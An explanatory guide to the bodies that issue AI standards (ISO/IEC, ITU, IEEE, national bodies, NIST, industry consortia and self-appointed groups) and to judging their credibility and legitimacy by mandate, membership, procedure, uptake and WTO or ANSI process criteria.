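# Who Issues AI Standards, and How to Judge Whether They Deserve Trust

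## What an AI standard is and why its issuer matters

A standard is a document that sets requirements, methods or guidance for common and repeated use. Compliance is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Some standards let products work together, as when neighbouring railways lay track to the same gauge, and others deal with safety or quality. Standards for artificial intelligence (AI) do both. ISO/IEC 22989 defines basic AI terms, ISO/IEC TS 12791 describes ways to measure and treat unwanted bias in an AI system, and ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation should manage the AI it builds or uses. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose members are national standards organisations, issue all three.

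Many AI standards carry no such prefix. Companies, trade groups and professional societies publish documents that look much the same and use the same vocabulary. Most buyers and regulators can't test the technical content of these documents themselves, but they can find out who wrote them and how, so the issuer is a sensible place to start.

### Laws, codes, benchmarks and company policies

A law binds everyone within its scope. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, a mandatory document is a technical regulation and a voluntary one is a standard. Even there the distinction is unclear, and *The 'Standard' in the GATT/WTO TBT Agreements*, an article in the *Journal of World Trade*, attributes regulatory uncertainty to the lack of a clear definition. A legislature can also make a standard mandatory by citing it in a statute, without changing the standard's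 text.

A code of practice describes how a particular group ought to behave, often to comply with a particular law. The EU has one for providers of general-purpose AI models, which the International Chamber of Commerce's *AI governance and standards* (2025) describes as a bridge until formal standards exist. Such a code serves a similar purpose to a standard. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026), a study of how regulators learn under the EU's AI Act, puts the European AI Office, when it writes such codes, in the same category as the standards bodies, because both turn abstract legal duties into details a company can follow. Codes and standards differ in who adopts them and by what process.

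A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring method. It produces a score, but somebody else has to decide what score is good enough. A company policy, such as an AI developer's safety framework for handling dangerous capabilities, binds only the company that wrote it, and the company can usually change it.

These categories overlap. For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 AI standards experts and found that benchmarks from the engineering consortium MLCommons, technical reports from the Frontier Model Forum (an industry group) and guidance from government AI institutes often function much like formal standards. Interviewees gave this overlap as one reason few organisations adopt the formal ones.

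### The narrow and the wide definition

ISO and IEC define a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012) similarly reserves the word for technical specifications that a recognised standardisation body has adopted, and it lists only three international bodies: ISO, IEC and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). A specification from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society that has written AI standards for years, is therefore not an international standard under EU law, regardless of its quality.

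In 2011, the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli proposed a much wider definition of international standards as rules that expert bodies establish for the quality or performance of a practice, procedure or product, whether those rules hold *de jure* (through law) or *de facto* (through use). This includes standards from business consortia and open-source communities. Roberts and Ziosi considered this definition but decided not to use it, because it covers too many kinds of document to analyse together. *Standardizing Intelligence* (2025), a paper on making generative AI comply with standards, deliberately does not limit itself to recognised organisations.

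The choice of definition decides whether some of the most widely used AI specifications count as standards. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common format through which AI agents use outside tools. Anthropic released it in November 2024, and OpenAI began supporting it four months later. By 2026 it connected more than 170,000 tools, according to *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026). In December 2025 Anthropic gave it to the Agentic AI Foundation, a consortium it had set up with OpenAI, Google and others under the Linux Foundation. MCP is a standard only under the wide definition. *Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019) had already noted that software libraries such as PyTorch and TensorFlow became standards through use.

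The narrow definition would have left out TCP/IP, the protocols on which the internet runs, but included their rival, Open Systems Interconnection (OSI). ISO and the predecessor of the ITU's standards arm developed OSI in the 1980s, and the European Community and IBM endorsed it. TCP/IP came out of a research community that the US Department of Defense funded, and the Internet Engineering Task Force, which now maintains it, gives governments no formal role. Bucknall and colleagues recount that by the early 1990s many ISO committees were coordinating their OSI work over email that ran on TCP/IP. OSI then all but disappeared as a working system.

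The wide definition of a standard is more useful here, provided that the issuer's standing is judged separately. The narrow definition requires approval by a recognised body, which settles too much in advance for someone deciding how much weight a document deserves. Such approval is important, but it needs weighing along with the other facts about the standard.

### From standard to certificate to accreditation

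A standard is only text, so it can't reassure anybody until someone checks that a product or organisation meets it. This checking is usually called conformity assessment (ISO, *Conformity assessment*). It can be a laboratory test, an inspection or an audit, and either the maker or an outsider can do it.

Suppose a firm sells software for sorting job applications, and a city council wants some assurance before buying it. The firm decides to follow ISO/IEC 42001 and sets up the risk assessments, records and responsibilities that the standard requires. It then hires an independent certification body, whose auditors check whether the firm really works that way. If they are satisfied, the body issues a certificate, which is its written assurance that the firm meets the requirements.

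Accreditation gives the council a reason to believe the auditors. An accreditation body examines the certifier and confirms that it is competent to certify. In Britain, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) does this, and it vouches for certifiers' impartiality as well as their competence, according to the UK government's *The UK's National Quality Infrastructure*. Impartiality is a concern because the same organisation may issue standards and sell certification, as BSI, the UK's national standards body, does. In March 2026 BSI (2026) announced that it had become the first certifier accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 by all three of the British, Dutch and North American accreditation bodies.

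ISO takes part only at the start of this chain and certifies nobody, so a claim to be "certified by ISO" is always wrong and may be dishonest. ISO notes that accreditation is not compulsory and that a certifier without it is not necessarily disreputable, but the council would then have to judge the certifier's competence for itself. An audit also checks only what the standard covers. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI, so even a flawless audit would not show the council that the software ranks applicants fairly.

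### Why legislators hand over the detail

Governments can write technical rules themselves. The US federal standard for children's car seats is more than 18,000 words long, and the Ada Lovelace Institute's *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* (2023) notes that it even specifies the water temperature for washing the test dummies' clothes. A legislature that wanted to regulate AI this way would need expertise that is mostly found in industry, and it would have to keep amending the text as the technology changed.

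A law can instead state the required result and leave the method to a standards body. The EU's AI Act does this, with obligations that describe outcomes and processes. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) explains that without standards to fill in these obligations, every provider would have to invent its own proof of compliance, and assessors would find the evidence hard to compare. A company that follows a standard the EU has officially cited gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities presume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. World Trade Organization rules also encourage countries to base technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist.

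Legislators who rely on standards give up some control over choices that are only partly technical. In its request for AI standards, the European Commission asks for data that are "representative". The Ada Lovelace Institute asks whether that is a mathematical property, a legal matter or a moral question, and if it is all three, how a committee is supposed to reconcile them. The same difficulty arises with robustness, because somebody has to decide how much testing is enough and which failures matter most. Engineers from industry do much of this work, because they have the expertise and their employers can pay for their time. Membership fees keep others out. Drafts are usually not public, and a finished standard can cost hundreds of pounds to read.

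Some standards bodies have responded by avoiding contested questions. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) observes that fundamental rights and ethics end up in technical reports that contain no requirements, partly because standards development is perceived to lack democratic legitimacy. This avoids overreach, but the standards that do set requirements still contain value judgements, expressed in technical terms.

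Governments need not delegate everything to standards bodies. Even the International Chamber of Commerce, which represents business and favours market-driven standards, accepts that a standard cannot extend a regulation or replace the role of government. Courts can also still find that a company that met a standard broke discrimination law, although in practice compliance tends to help the company's defence.

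### Credibility and legitimacy

When people say that nobody should trust a particular standard, they may mean that the standard is bad or that its issuer had no right to set it.

The first complaint is about credibility. A body is credible when people have good reason to believe that its standards are competently made and that meeting them shows what it is supposed to show. The second is about legitimacy, the accepted right of a body to set rules for others, whether or not each rule is technically good. Writers on standards do not always distinguish the two. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026), for instance, makes the credibility of quickly written AI standards depend on transparent design, repeated validation, and visible adoption by regulators and markets. Validation is evidence of competence, but adoption is weaker evidence because companies also adopt a standard when their customers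 or competitors leave them little choice.

Werle and Iversen (2006) argue in *Promoting Legitimacy in Technical Standardization* that even voluntary standards need some democratic legitimacy, and MCP illustrates why. Anyone may design a rival protocol, but a protocol becomes more valuable as more people use it, and most of the companies that could back a rival already support MCP. Whoever controls the specification therefore has power over developers who never agreed to it.

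Political scientists trace legitimacy to three sources. Fritz Scharpf, writing about the European Union, identified the first two, input and output. A rule has input legitimacy when the people who live under it had a say in it and the rule-makers responded to them. It has output legitimacy when it solves the problem it addresses. Schmidt, in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added throughput, the process between input and output, which she described as governance "with the people". Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, judge that process by whether decision-makers answer for what they do, whether outsiders can see how they decide, and how inclusive and open the process is to civil society. For a standards committee, input legitimacy depends on who has a seat, throughput legitimacy on whether the committee publishes drafts and answers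 objections, and output legitimacy on whether the finished standard reduces the harm it addresses or lets machines work together. The book chapter *Legitimacy of ICT Standardization* treats this framework as the most relevant one for information technology standards.

Scholars often assume that good results (output) can offset thin participation (input), or the reverse. Schmidt and Wood hold that good procedure (throughput) cannot make up for bad results or for the absence of the people affected, though bad procedure can cast doubt on both results and participation. A standards body that responds to criticism only by citing its rulebook has therefore given an incomplete answer. Bucknall and colleagues apply this scheme to MCP and get a mixed result. Open contribution may help input, but the foundation caps its top membership tier at eight members, each with a seat on the governing board.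 Open-source development makes the work visible, but the community has no means of removing MCP's leaders. Bucknall and colleagues do not assess MCP's output.

A standard can be credible without being legitimate. Suppose that a chip manufacturer publishes a test for whether an AI model will reveal private training data. University laboratories repeat the test on fifty models, and the results match what attackers later extract. The manufacturer then issues a standard under which a model that leaks fewer than one record in a million is fit for use in hospitals. The standard is credible because a model that passes does leak that little. But no patient, hospital or regulator helped to choose that limit, and nobody gave the manufacturer the right to choose it for them.

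Suppose that a national standards body spends three years on a standard for medical chatbots. Patients, doctors, insurers and developers all have votes, and the body publishes each draft and replies to every comment. The standard requires a chatbot to pass a 200-question exam. Within a year it turns out that chatbots that pass give dangerous advice about as often as chatbots that fail. The body had every right to issue the standard, but a certificate of compliance is little evidence that a chatbot is safe.

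Legitimacy belongs to the body that issues standards, and it grows or shrinks over many decisions. The chatbot standard did not work, so it also lacks output legitimacy, and here the two ideas overlap. But one useless standard does not end a body's right to issue standards, just as one foolish statute does not end a parliament's right to legislate, though a long run of them might. ISO's *International standards and “private standards”* (2010) concedes the converse about ISO's competitors. It allows that standards from outside the formal system may be perfectly valid for their purpose, but insists that they do not follow that system's disciplines. ISO has an interest in that argument, but the distinction is sound.

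A reader can judge an AI standard by checking six things in order. The first is the issuer, because the type of body determines which rules the drafters had to follow. The second is the procedure they actually followed, and the third is who took part and who was missing. The fourth is uptake, meaning actual use in products, contracts and certificates, and the fifth is recognition, meaning whether a public authority gives the standard any legal effect. The sixth is the choice of forum. Companies and governments sometimes pick a standards body because it is likely to give them the result they want, which is known as forum shopping. This check comes last because an outsider can recognise forum shopping only after learning how the chosen body compares with the others that were available.

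## Identifying what kind of body issued a standard

AI standards come from roughly four kinds of organisation. Formal standards bodies, such as ISO, follow published consensus procedures, and governments recognise them as standard-setters. Government agencies write technical documents under powers that a legislature gave them. Consortia are groups of firms or other organisations, usually fee-paying, that write specifications under their own rules. Self-constituted bodies issue standards on a mandate they gave themselves.

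Consortia and self-constituted bodies are easy to confuse because neither gets its mandate from outside. In practice, a consortium writes mostly for the firms that joined it, while a self-constituted body writes rules for people who have not joined it. Some groups do both. The distinction will matter for the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning.

A document's title does little to show what kind of body issued it. *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations* (Schiff, 2026) classes Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard as an internal company framework, along with Google's AI Principles.

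### How many AI standards exist

Nobody has an exact count of AI standards, and the main counts run from about 500 to almost 900. ITU, a United Nations agency, launched the AI Standards Exchange Database in July 2025 with ISO, IEC, IEEE and other partners. The database held more than 700 standards and technical reports at the time, according to Digital Watch's *High-level AI Standards panel* (2025), a record of the launch. By June 2026, ITU's *AI Standards Exchange Database* put the total at more than 870. The AI Standards Hub's *Standards Database*, which the Alan Turing Institute in London operates, covers more than 500.

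Both databases include drafts, so many of the entries are documents that nobody can follow yet. For example, in June 2026 ISO listed 43 published documents and 49 in development from ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI. At least eight of those 49 would only amend or replace documents that the committee had already published.

Counts of AI standards also depend on what people call AI. Six of SC 42's 43 published documents are about big data. IEEE SA's *IEEE portfolio of AIS technology and impact standards and standards projects* includes a 2010 standard for diagnostic software and a 2020 standard for augmented-reality training.

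The standards bodies supply the entries in the Exchange Database themselves. The first contributors were ISO, IEC, ITU, IEEE and the Internet Engineering Task Force. *AI for Good 2026* (Onoe, 2026) reports that the European body ETSI and South Korea's TTA had joined them by July 2026. Some of the growth from 700 to 870 entries therefore probably reflects new contributors rather than new standards. One prolific organisation can also dominate a count. *ITU Telecommunication Standardization Sector (ITU-T)* (Restivo, 2025) reports more than 400 AI standards and reports from ITU, including drafts, and just over 700 entries in the whole database.

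ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* explains that the database links to the pages where readers can download or buy the documents, rather than storing them. Although a listing isn't an endorsement, a buyer can learn from it that a document exists, who issued it and whether it is finished.

For a study of AI standards, Schiff sorted 517 entries from the Hub by domain, topic, type and issuing body, using the Hub's own categories. ISO/IEC, IEEE and ITU each had more than 50. The entries cover fewer than 517 distinct standards because the Hub sometimes lists each version separately. IEEE 3302, for example, has three entries.

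Schiff identifies five problems. Ideas such as fairness are contested and hard to turn into requirements, so drafters tend to produce either guidance too vague to apply or checklists that ignore context. Most standards are voluntary, so a company can follow only the convenient parts and advertise the result. Competing standards leave organisations unsure which to adopt. Consensus takes so long that AI has often changed before a standard appears. Governments and companies with rival interests struggle to agree on global rules.

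The tally is weaker evidence for these problems than its size suggests. Sorting standards by category shows that they are numerous and varied, but not that their contents overlap. The evidence for the five problems is mostly earlier research and argument. Large numbers of standards are also normal in technology. Schiff cites a 2010 study that found more than 250 technical standards in a single laptop, though those mostly cover different parts of the machine. In AI, ISO/IEC 23894 and the US government's AI Risk Management Framework both cover how an organisation should manage AI risk. A company may have to choose between them, and it can start by finding out who issued each.

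### Formal standards bodies and government agencies

The table covers the main official or officially recognised issuers. The IEEE Standards Association is a borderline case because the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits it, but EU law does not include it among recognised standards bodies.

| Issuer | Source of mandate | Who may join | Who votes | What it publishes on AI | Who pays |
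|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 | ISO and IEC | National standards bodies, which send experts | National standards bodies | 43 documents, with 49 in development (June 2026) | National bodies, buyers of standards, experts' employers |
| ITU | International treaty | Governments; companies and universities as non-state members | Governments, though companies take part in most approvals | More than 400 standards and reports, including drafts | Governments and other members |
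| IEEE Standards Association | IEEE, a professional society | Individuals and organisations | Anyone who joins, or pays for a single ballot | More than 100 AI-related standards | Members, voters, buyers of standards |
| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | CEN and CENELEC, which EU law recognises | Experts nominated by national bodies | National bodies, by weighted vote | 24 standards (May 2026), with others in preparation for the AI Act | National bodies, the EU, experts' employers |
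| ETSI | Its members; EU law recognises it | Companies, universities and public bodies | Members, plus national votes on European standards | Mainly AI security | Members and the EU |
| National bodies, such as BSI | Government recognition or national law | Local experts and organisations | Varies by country | Adopted international texts and some of their own | Members, buyers, sometimes the state |
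| NIST | US federal law | Nobody, but anyone may comment | Nobody; the agency decides | The AI Risk Management Framework and related guidance | US taxpayers |
| China's national committees | The Chinese state | Approved companies, institutes and agencies | Committee members, subject to state approval | National standards, some of them mandatory | The state and participating organisations |

SC 42's members are countries, so a company cannot vote on it. Diab (2023), in *SC 42 Summary of Plenary Outcomes*, counted 37 participating members and 23 observers. An engineer who wants a say has to join a national committee first. In Luxembourg, a single commission gives access to both SC 42 and its European counterpart, JTC 21, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a guide from ILNAS, the country's standards institute. Singapore's committee has one co-chair from the accountancy firm KPMG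 and another from AI Singapore, a national research programme, according to IMDA, the country's media and communications regulator. A country's vote may therefore reflect the views of a small group of local specialists, and anyone who wants to know whose views they were has to look up the national committee.

JTC 21 belongs to two European organisations, CEN and CENELEC, and also works through countries. CEN-CENELEC's *European Standardization* counts 43 national members in 34 countries. According to CEN-CENELEC's *European Standards*, once the members approve a European standard, every member country must adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standard. Countries have no such general duty to adopt ISO's standards, so an SC 42 text can't displace a national standard the way a JTC 21 text can, unless JTC 21 adopts the SC 42 text, which it often considers doing.

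Only governments can vote at ITU, but they hardly ever do. In a training presentation, *Decision-making and collaboration in ITU-T*, ITU official Campos (2022) mentions having seen one formal vote in more than 25 years. If a standard has policy or regulatory implications, one government at the final meeting can block it. Other standards go through a faster process in which companies can also comment. Between 2010 and 2021, about three-quarters of these passed without any comments, and the few that reached a final meeting failed only if at least two governments objected. ITU approval of a technical standard therefore often means that no member raised a problem, which is weaker evidence than a review by governments would be.

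IEEE allows individuals to vote on standards on their own behalf. They can join its standards association or pay a fee for a single ballot, which IEEE SA says costs about as much as a year's membership. Organisations have separate ballots. At the Exchange Database launch, IEEE's president cited its 500,000 members in 190 countries, but only those who sign up before a standard's ballot opens can vote on it.

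ETSI specialises in telecommunications and information technology. It has more than 900 member organisations, including companies, universities and governments, according to ETSI (2026). They take part directly rather than through national bodies, but a full European standard also needs national votes, according to Small Business Standards' *How are standards drafted*. The letters "EN" on ETSI's AI security standard, EN 304 223, therefore show that countries voted on it. ETSI's technical specifications, marked "TS", do not go through that national vote.

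The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a government agency, though its name suggests a standards body like BSI. Its staff wrote the AI Risk Management Framework after public consultation and released it in 2023 for voluntary use.

In China, the Standardization Administration (SAC) oversees the national committees. One of them, TC260, handles cybersecurity and has written security requirements for generative AI services. Chinese national standards marked "GB" are mandatory and those marked "GB/T" are recommended, so a foreign buyer can't assume that a "standard" is voluntary. China's labelling standard for AI-generated content, which took effect in September 2025, is mandatory. SAC is also active internationally, and ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) lists its nominee as head of one of SC 42's working groups.

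### Consortia

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Only companies that develop the most advanced general-purpose models can join, and the members fund the organisation. The Forum publishes reports on subjects such as testing models for dangerous capabilities and writing a company safety framework. Its members have information about these systems that outsiders lack, but they are also the companies that any resulting standard would constrain. The Forum's reports are good evidence of what leading developers can agree on, though others may not have accepted it.

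MLCommons has a broader membership of companies and academics and mainly publishes benchmarks. Its AILuminate suite tests chat models against 12 types of hazard. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose leading members are technology and media companies, writes a specification for attaching a record of origin and edits to an image or video. The Coalition for Health AI brings together American hospitals, technology companies and patient groups. Its guides and template for describing a medical AI product are for hospitals deciding whether to buy one.

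OASIS and the Linux Foundation host many separate projects. OASIS has written open technical standards since the 1990s under rules that apply across its technical committees, and it hosts the Coalition for Secure AI, a group of companies that publishes security guidance. The Linux Foundation gives each project its own charter, so a reader can learn little about who controlled a specification's text from the foundation's name on it. The reader has to check the project's charter to see who appoints the technical leaders.

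Consortia often have links with the formal standards system. ISO lists MLCommons among the organisations in liaison with SC 42, along with the Partnership on AI, Consumers International and the European Trade Union Confederation. A liaison organisation can see documents and contribute to discussions but cannot vote. MLCommons can therefore comment on SC 42's drafts, but SC 42 has not approved MLCommons' benchmarks.

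### Bodies that appointed themselves

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also sells insurance against failures by AI agents, launched it in 2025. The company loses money when insured agents cause damage, so it has a reason to want a demanding standard. But it also needs customers, and a standard that few agents can meet would attract few of them. No public authority decides how the company should balance these interests.

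ForHumanity, a US non-profit, writes criteria for auditing AI systems, and the World Digital Technology Academy in Geneva issues methods for testing their security. Neither a legislature nor a recognised standards body asked them to. Their documents can still be useful, since groups that set themselves up can work quickly and cover subjects that formal committees have neglected. But the buyer must find out things that would already be settled for an ISO standard.

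### Placing an unfamiliar issuer

Five questions are usually enough to place a body that the reader has never heard of:

- Who gave it its mandate?
- Can an outsider join, and does joining bring a vote?
- Are its rules and minutes public?
- Who can appeal against a decision?
- Does it sell certificates against its own standard?

A body's account of its mandate should name a law, a treaty or another organisation, and the claim needs to be checked against that source. If a body says that a ministry asked it to write a standard, the request should appear on the ministry's own site.

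Who can join and who can vote are separate questions, because many organisations accept comments from anyone but leave the decision to a board. According to CEN's *Formal Vote*, three well-established outside organisations, representing consumers, environmental groups and trade unions, can submit an opinion when national members take the final vote on a draft, but they cannot vote.

Formal bodies are more open about their rules than about their records. ISO publishes its procedures but keeps SC 42's working documents behind a login. According to the European Ombudsman, a complainant asked the European Commission in May 2025 for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and the minutes of one of its working groups. Few issuers publish full minutes, so readers can't conclude much about a small body that doesn't. Missing rules are more serious, because without them nobody can tell whether the body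 followed its own procedure.

Rights of appeal show whom a body considers itself answerable to. In ISO, only national bodies can appeal, so a company with a complaint has to persuade its own national body to take it up. A consortium might hear appeals only from its members. People affected by a standard who have no way to object can still refuse to use it, but refusing doesn't help much once their customers demand it.

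Selling certificates creates a conflict of interest, because the issuer earns more when more applicants pass. Well-known bodies can have this conflict too. BSI and IEEE both have certification schemes, and Schiff's typology includes IEEE's, CertifAIEd. The usual protection is a separate, accredited auditor.

ForHumanity is a useful example because it is little known outside the field but has some connection with the official system. Ryan Carrier founded it in 2016, and it set its own mandate. Outsiders can join as volunteers and help draft the audit criteria. That may not give them a vote, so a buyer should ask who approves the final text and whether volunteers' objections can block it. The buyer should also ask for the written rules on appeals, and whether they cover a company that failed an audit or a person harmed by an audited system.

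ForHumanity trains auditors and licenses its criteria but leaves the audits to others. This is better than having the same organization write the standard and issue the certificates. ForHumanity still has a financial interest in wide use of its criteria, and the auditors may have learned to apply them in its own courses. A buyer would want evidence that an accreditation body with no stake in the scheme had examined the auditor.

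One sign of outside acceptance is that the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024), from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), named ForHumanity among the partner or liaison organisations that could tell outsiders about JTC 21's work. The others included Equinet, a network of equality bodies, and the children's rights group 5Rights. This suggests that people inside the European system considered ForHumanity worth hearing. But the listing gave ForHumanity no vote on European standards and did not make its criteria a European standard. ForHumanity is therefore a self-constituted body with open participation, and the weight of its criteria depends on their content and on who audits against them.

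### Cases that are hard to classify

Some issuers look more official than they are. The World Digital Technology Academy is a non-governmental organisation, but it has described itself as working under the guidance of the UN framework. In April 2024 it presented its first two AI security standards at an event alongside a UN science and technology meeting in Geneva. It gives its standards serial numbers, much as ISO does. ITU, a UN agency, is also in Geneva, so a hurried reader could easily assume that the two have similar standing. Presenting standards at a UN venue does not mean that the UN approved them, and only a resolution or agreement naming the academy would show that the UN had delegated anything to it. The academy credits experts from large Chinese and American technology companies, and their test methods may well be competent, but their involvement is evidence of credibility, not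 of a public mandate.

An official body can also publish documents under its name that it has not adopted as standards. ITU sets up temporary focus groups to explore new subjects, and people from outside ITU can take part. Their reports carry ITU's name but have not gone through the approval process for an ITU standard, which ITU calls a Recommendation. Readers can tell which kind of document they have from its label. CADE's *ITU publishes new standard for assessing AI foundation models* (2026) reports that ITU approved ITU-T F.748.77, a Recommendation on assessing foundation models (large general-purpose models), in December 2025.

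Specifications also move from one kind of issuer to another. SPDX, a format for listing the components of a piece of software, began as a Linux Foundation project and became ISO/IEC 5962 in 2021. C2PA has also taken its specification to ISO. ISO has special routes for outside specifications, some of them fast, and national bodies vote on whether to approve them. Approval gives a specification standing it lacked, but the consortium made most of the design choices before the national bodies had a say. Comparing the two versions shows whether ISO's members changed anything important.

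ETSI's AI security standard, EN 304 223, builds on a UK government code of practice and on guidelines from British and American cybersecurity agencies, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. Unlike the code, which was government guidance, the standard has been through ETSI's procedure and a vote by countries. Yet a company that followed the code may already do much of what the standard requires. Countries also reuse formal standards. Singapore has adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a national standard, SS ISO/IEC 42001, so a supplier that claims to meet both the international and the Singaporean standard is claiming to meet a single set of requirements.

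NIST's framework is harder to classify. Schiff puts it among standards for organisational processes, beside ISO/IEC 42001, and companies use the two for similar purposes. But it is not a formal standard, because no committee of members approved it by consensus, and a state law that refers to it does not change how NIST wrote it. Its authority comes from NIST's position as a public agency with a duty under federal law, its open consultation and its reputation for technical work. That is a respectable basis, but it makes the framework dependent on one government. A new administration can direct NIST to revise it, whereas a change to an ISO standard needs the agreement of many countries.

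## Checking the procedure by which a standard was made

Once a reader knows what type of body issued a standard, the next step is to check whether the body's rules for making standards are sound and whether the drafters followed them. The World Trade Organization (WTO) has criteria for judging the rules behind international standards, and ANSI has criteria for American ones. To check whether the drafters followed the rules, the reader needs ballots, notices and replies to comments.

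### The WTO's six principles

The WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade obliges governments to use international standards where suitable ones exist, but it doesn't list which organisations' standards count as international. *International standards and the WTO TBT Agreement* (Wijkström and McDaniels, 2013) describes the tension between the firm obligation to use international standards and the flexibility over which ones to use, which has surfaced in WTO committees, negotiations and disputes. In 2000 the committee that oversees the agreement adopted six principles for developing international standards.

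| Principle | What it demands | Evidence that a body met it |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Early notice of new work, access to drafts, time for written comments | Dated notices, a public work programme, a log of comments and replies |
| Openness | Membership open without discrimination to relevant bodies from all WTO members, at every stage | Admission rules, and a record of who applied and who got in |
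| Impartiality and consensus | No privilege for any supplier, country or region, and an effort to reconcile conflicting views | Ballot results, written answers to objections, the employers of the chair and editors |
| Effectiveness and relevance | A response to real regulatory and market needs, without distorting competition | Requests from regulators, requirements that rival designs can meet, regular reviews |
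| Coherence | No duplication of other international bodies' work | A search for existing standards in the proposal, agreements with other bodies |
| Development dimension | Practical help for developing countries to take part | Travel funds, remote meetings, attendance by country |

An outsider can usually check transparency and openness from a standards body's website. Impartiality is harder to check because a committee can give everyone a chance to speak and still let one company's engineer write the text. The WTO doesn't certify compliance with its six principles, so a body's claim to follow them is only its own assessment.

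The principles have nevertheless spread well beyond the committee. *How does the regular work of WTO influence regional trade agreements?* (McDaniels, Molina and Wijkström, 2018) examines 260 regional trade agreements to see how far negotiators had adopted the principles, which it calls arguably the committee's most important decision in more than 20 years. Weiss (2016), writing for the American standards organisation ASTM, argues that under the principles a standard is international because of the process that produced it, whatever the body is called. That reading suits ASTM, whose members are individuals and organisations rather than countries.

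### ANSI's due-process requirements

ANSI accredits more than 200 American standards developers and approves their documents as American National Standards if the developers followed its due-process rules. One example is ANSI/CTA-2090, a standard from the Consumer Technology Association on trustworthy AI in health care.

Anyone directly and materially affected by a standard may take part. Fees must not be an undue barrier, and voters may not be required to join an organisation. The developer sorts voters into interest categories, such as producers and users, and seeks a balance between them. Usually this means that no category may hold a majority of the seats, or more than a third if the standard concerns safety. The developer must also announce the project, put the draft out for public comment and try to resolve every objection. It must show voters any unresolved objections and give them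 a chance to change their votes. Approval commonly requires a majority of the group to vote and two-thirds of those voting to approve. An objector can appeal to the developer and then to ANSI.

The records to ask for are the list of voters by category, the ballot result, the replies to objections and any appeal decisions. The list of voters won't reveal dominance, where one interest prevails through leverage rather than numbers. ANSI prohibits dominance but requires a test for it only when an affected party complains in writing, so the absence of a finding is weak evidence that no interest dominated.

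The WTO principles are mostly about fairness between countries, while ANSI's rules are about fairness between interests, so a standard can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, forty countries might all send engineers from large software companies, or a well-balanced American committee might include nobody from abroad.

### How the WTO applied the openness test

In 2012, the WTO's highest tribunal, the Appellate Body, examined openness in *US–Tuna II*, a dispute between Mexico and the United States. American rules denied the "dolphin-safe" label to tuna caught by encircling dolphins with nets. Mexico's fleet used that method under a regional treaty, the Agreement on the International Dolphin Conservation Program (AIDCP), which allowed the label if no dolphin died or suffered serious injury. Mexico argued that the AIDCP definition was a relevant international standard that the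 United States should have used. A first-instance panel agreed that the definition was an international standard but found that it would not have achieved the American objectives.

The Appellate Body reversed the finding that the standard was international. It held that an international standard must come from a body with recognised activities in standardisation and a membership open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members. It interpreted "open" using the six principles, which it treated as a subsequent agreement among WTO members about the treaty's meaning. A body therefore had to be open without discrimination at every stage of a standard's development.

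The AIDCP was open for signature for about a year to countries with a coast or a fishing interest in the area. Other countries could join later only if the existing parties agreed by consensus to invite them. Mexico called the invitation a formality, but the Appellate Body found no proof that it was automatic. It therefore held that the AIDCP was not open to all WTO members and was not an international standardising body under the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade. The United States still lost part of the case because its labelling rules discriminated against Mexican tuna.

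The ruling did not depend on whether the AIDCP's rules protected dolphins. By the same reasoning, an AI standards group that admits members by invitation would struggle to call its documents international standards under WTO law, even if they were technically excellent. The decision is less clear about a consortium that any company in the world can join for a fee, since the test concerns bodies from WTO members. The Appellate Body has been unable to refine the test since it lost its quorum in December 2019.

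### From proposal to published ISO/IEC standard

ISO and IEC share a rulebook, the ISO/IEC Directives. A new project usually starts with a proposal, which must be approved by two-thirds of the committee's participating members who vote. In a committee as large as SC 42, at least five of them must also nominate experts to do the work. ANSI's *ISO IEC ITU coordination* (2026) lists proposals on ballot in June 2026, with about 12 weeks for the vote and target timelines of 24 or 36 months.

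A working group of experts then writes a draft and sends it to the committee for comment. The committee's leaders judge whether there is consensus, meaning general agreement without sustained opposition on important issues, which doesn't require unanimity. If in doubt, they can rely on a two-thirds vote of participating members. Committees sometimes skip this stage.

Next comes the enquiry, when national bodies outside the committee can vote too. This stage can take months, as it did for SC 42's standard on logging, ISO/IEC 24970. According to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), ISO registered the draft on 17 September 2025 but scheduled the ballot to open only on 18 November, after translation. The ballot closed on 10 February 2026, and in July ILNAS still listed the standard as under development.

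If the enquiry succeeds but the committee makes technical changes, national bodies vote again on a final draft, usually over eight weeks. If it makes none, the standard can go straight to publication. ISO estimates that a standard usually takes about three years from first proposal to publication.

In both the enquiry and the final vote, at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members must be in favour, and no more than one-quarter of all votes may be negative. Abstentions and negative votes without technical reasons don't count.

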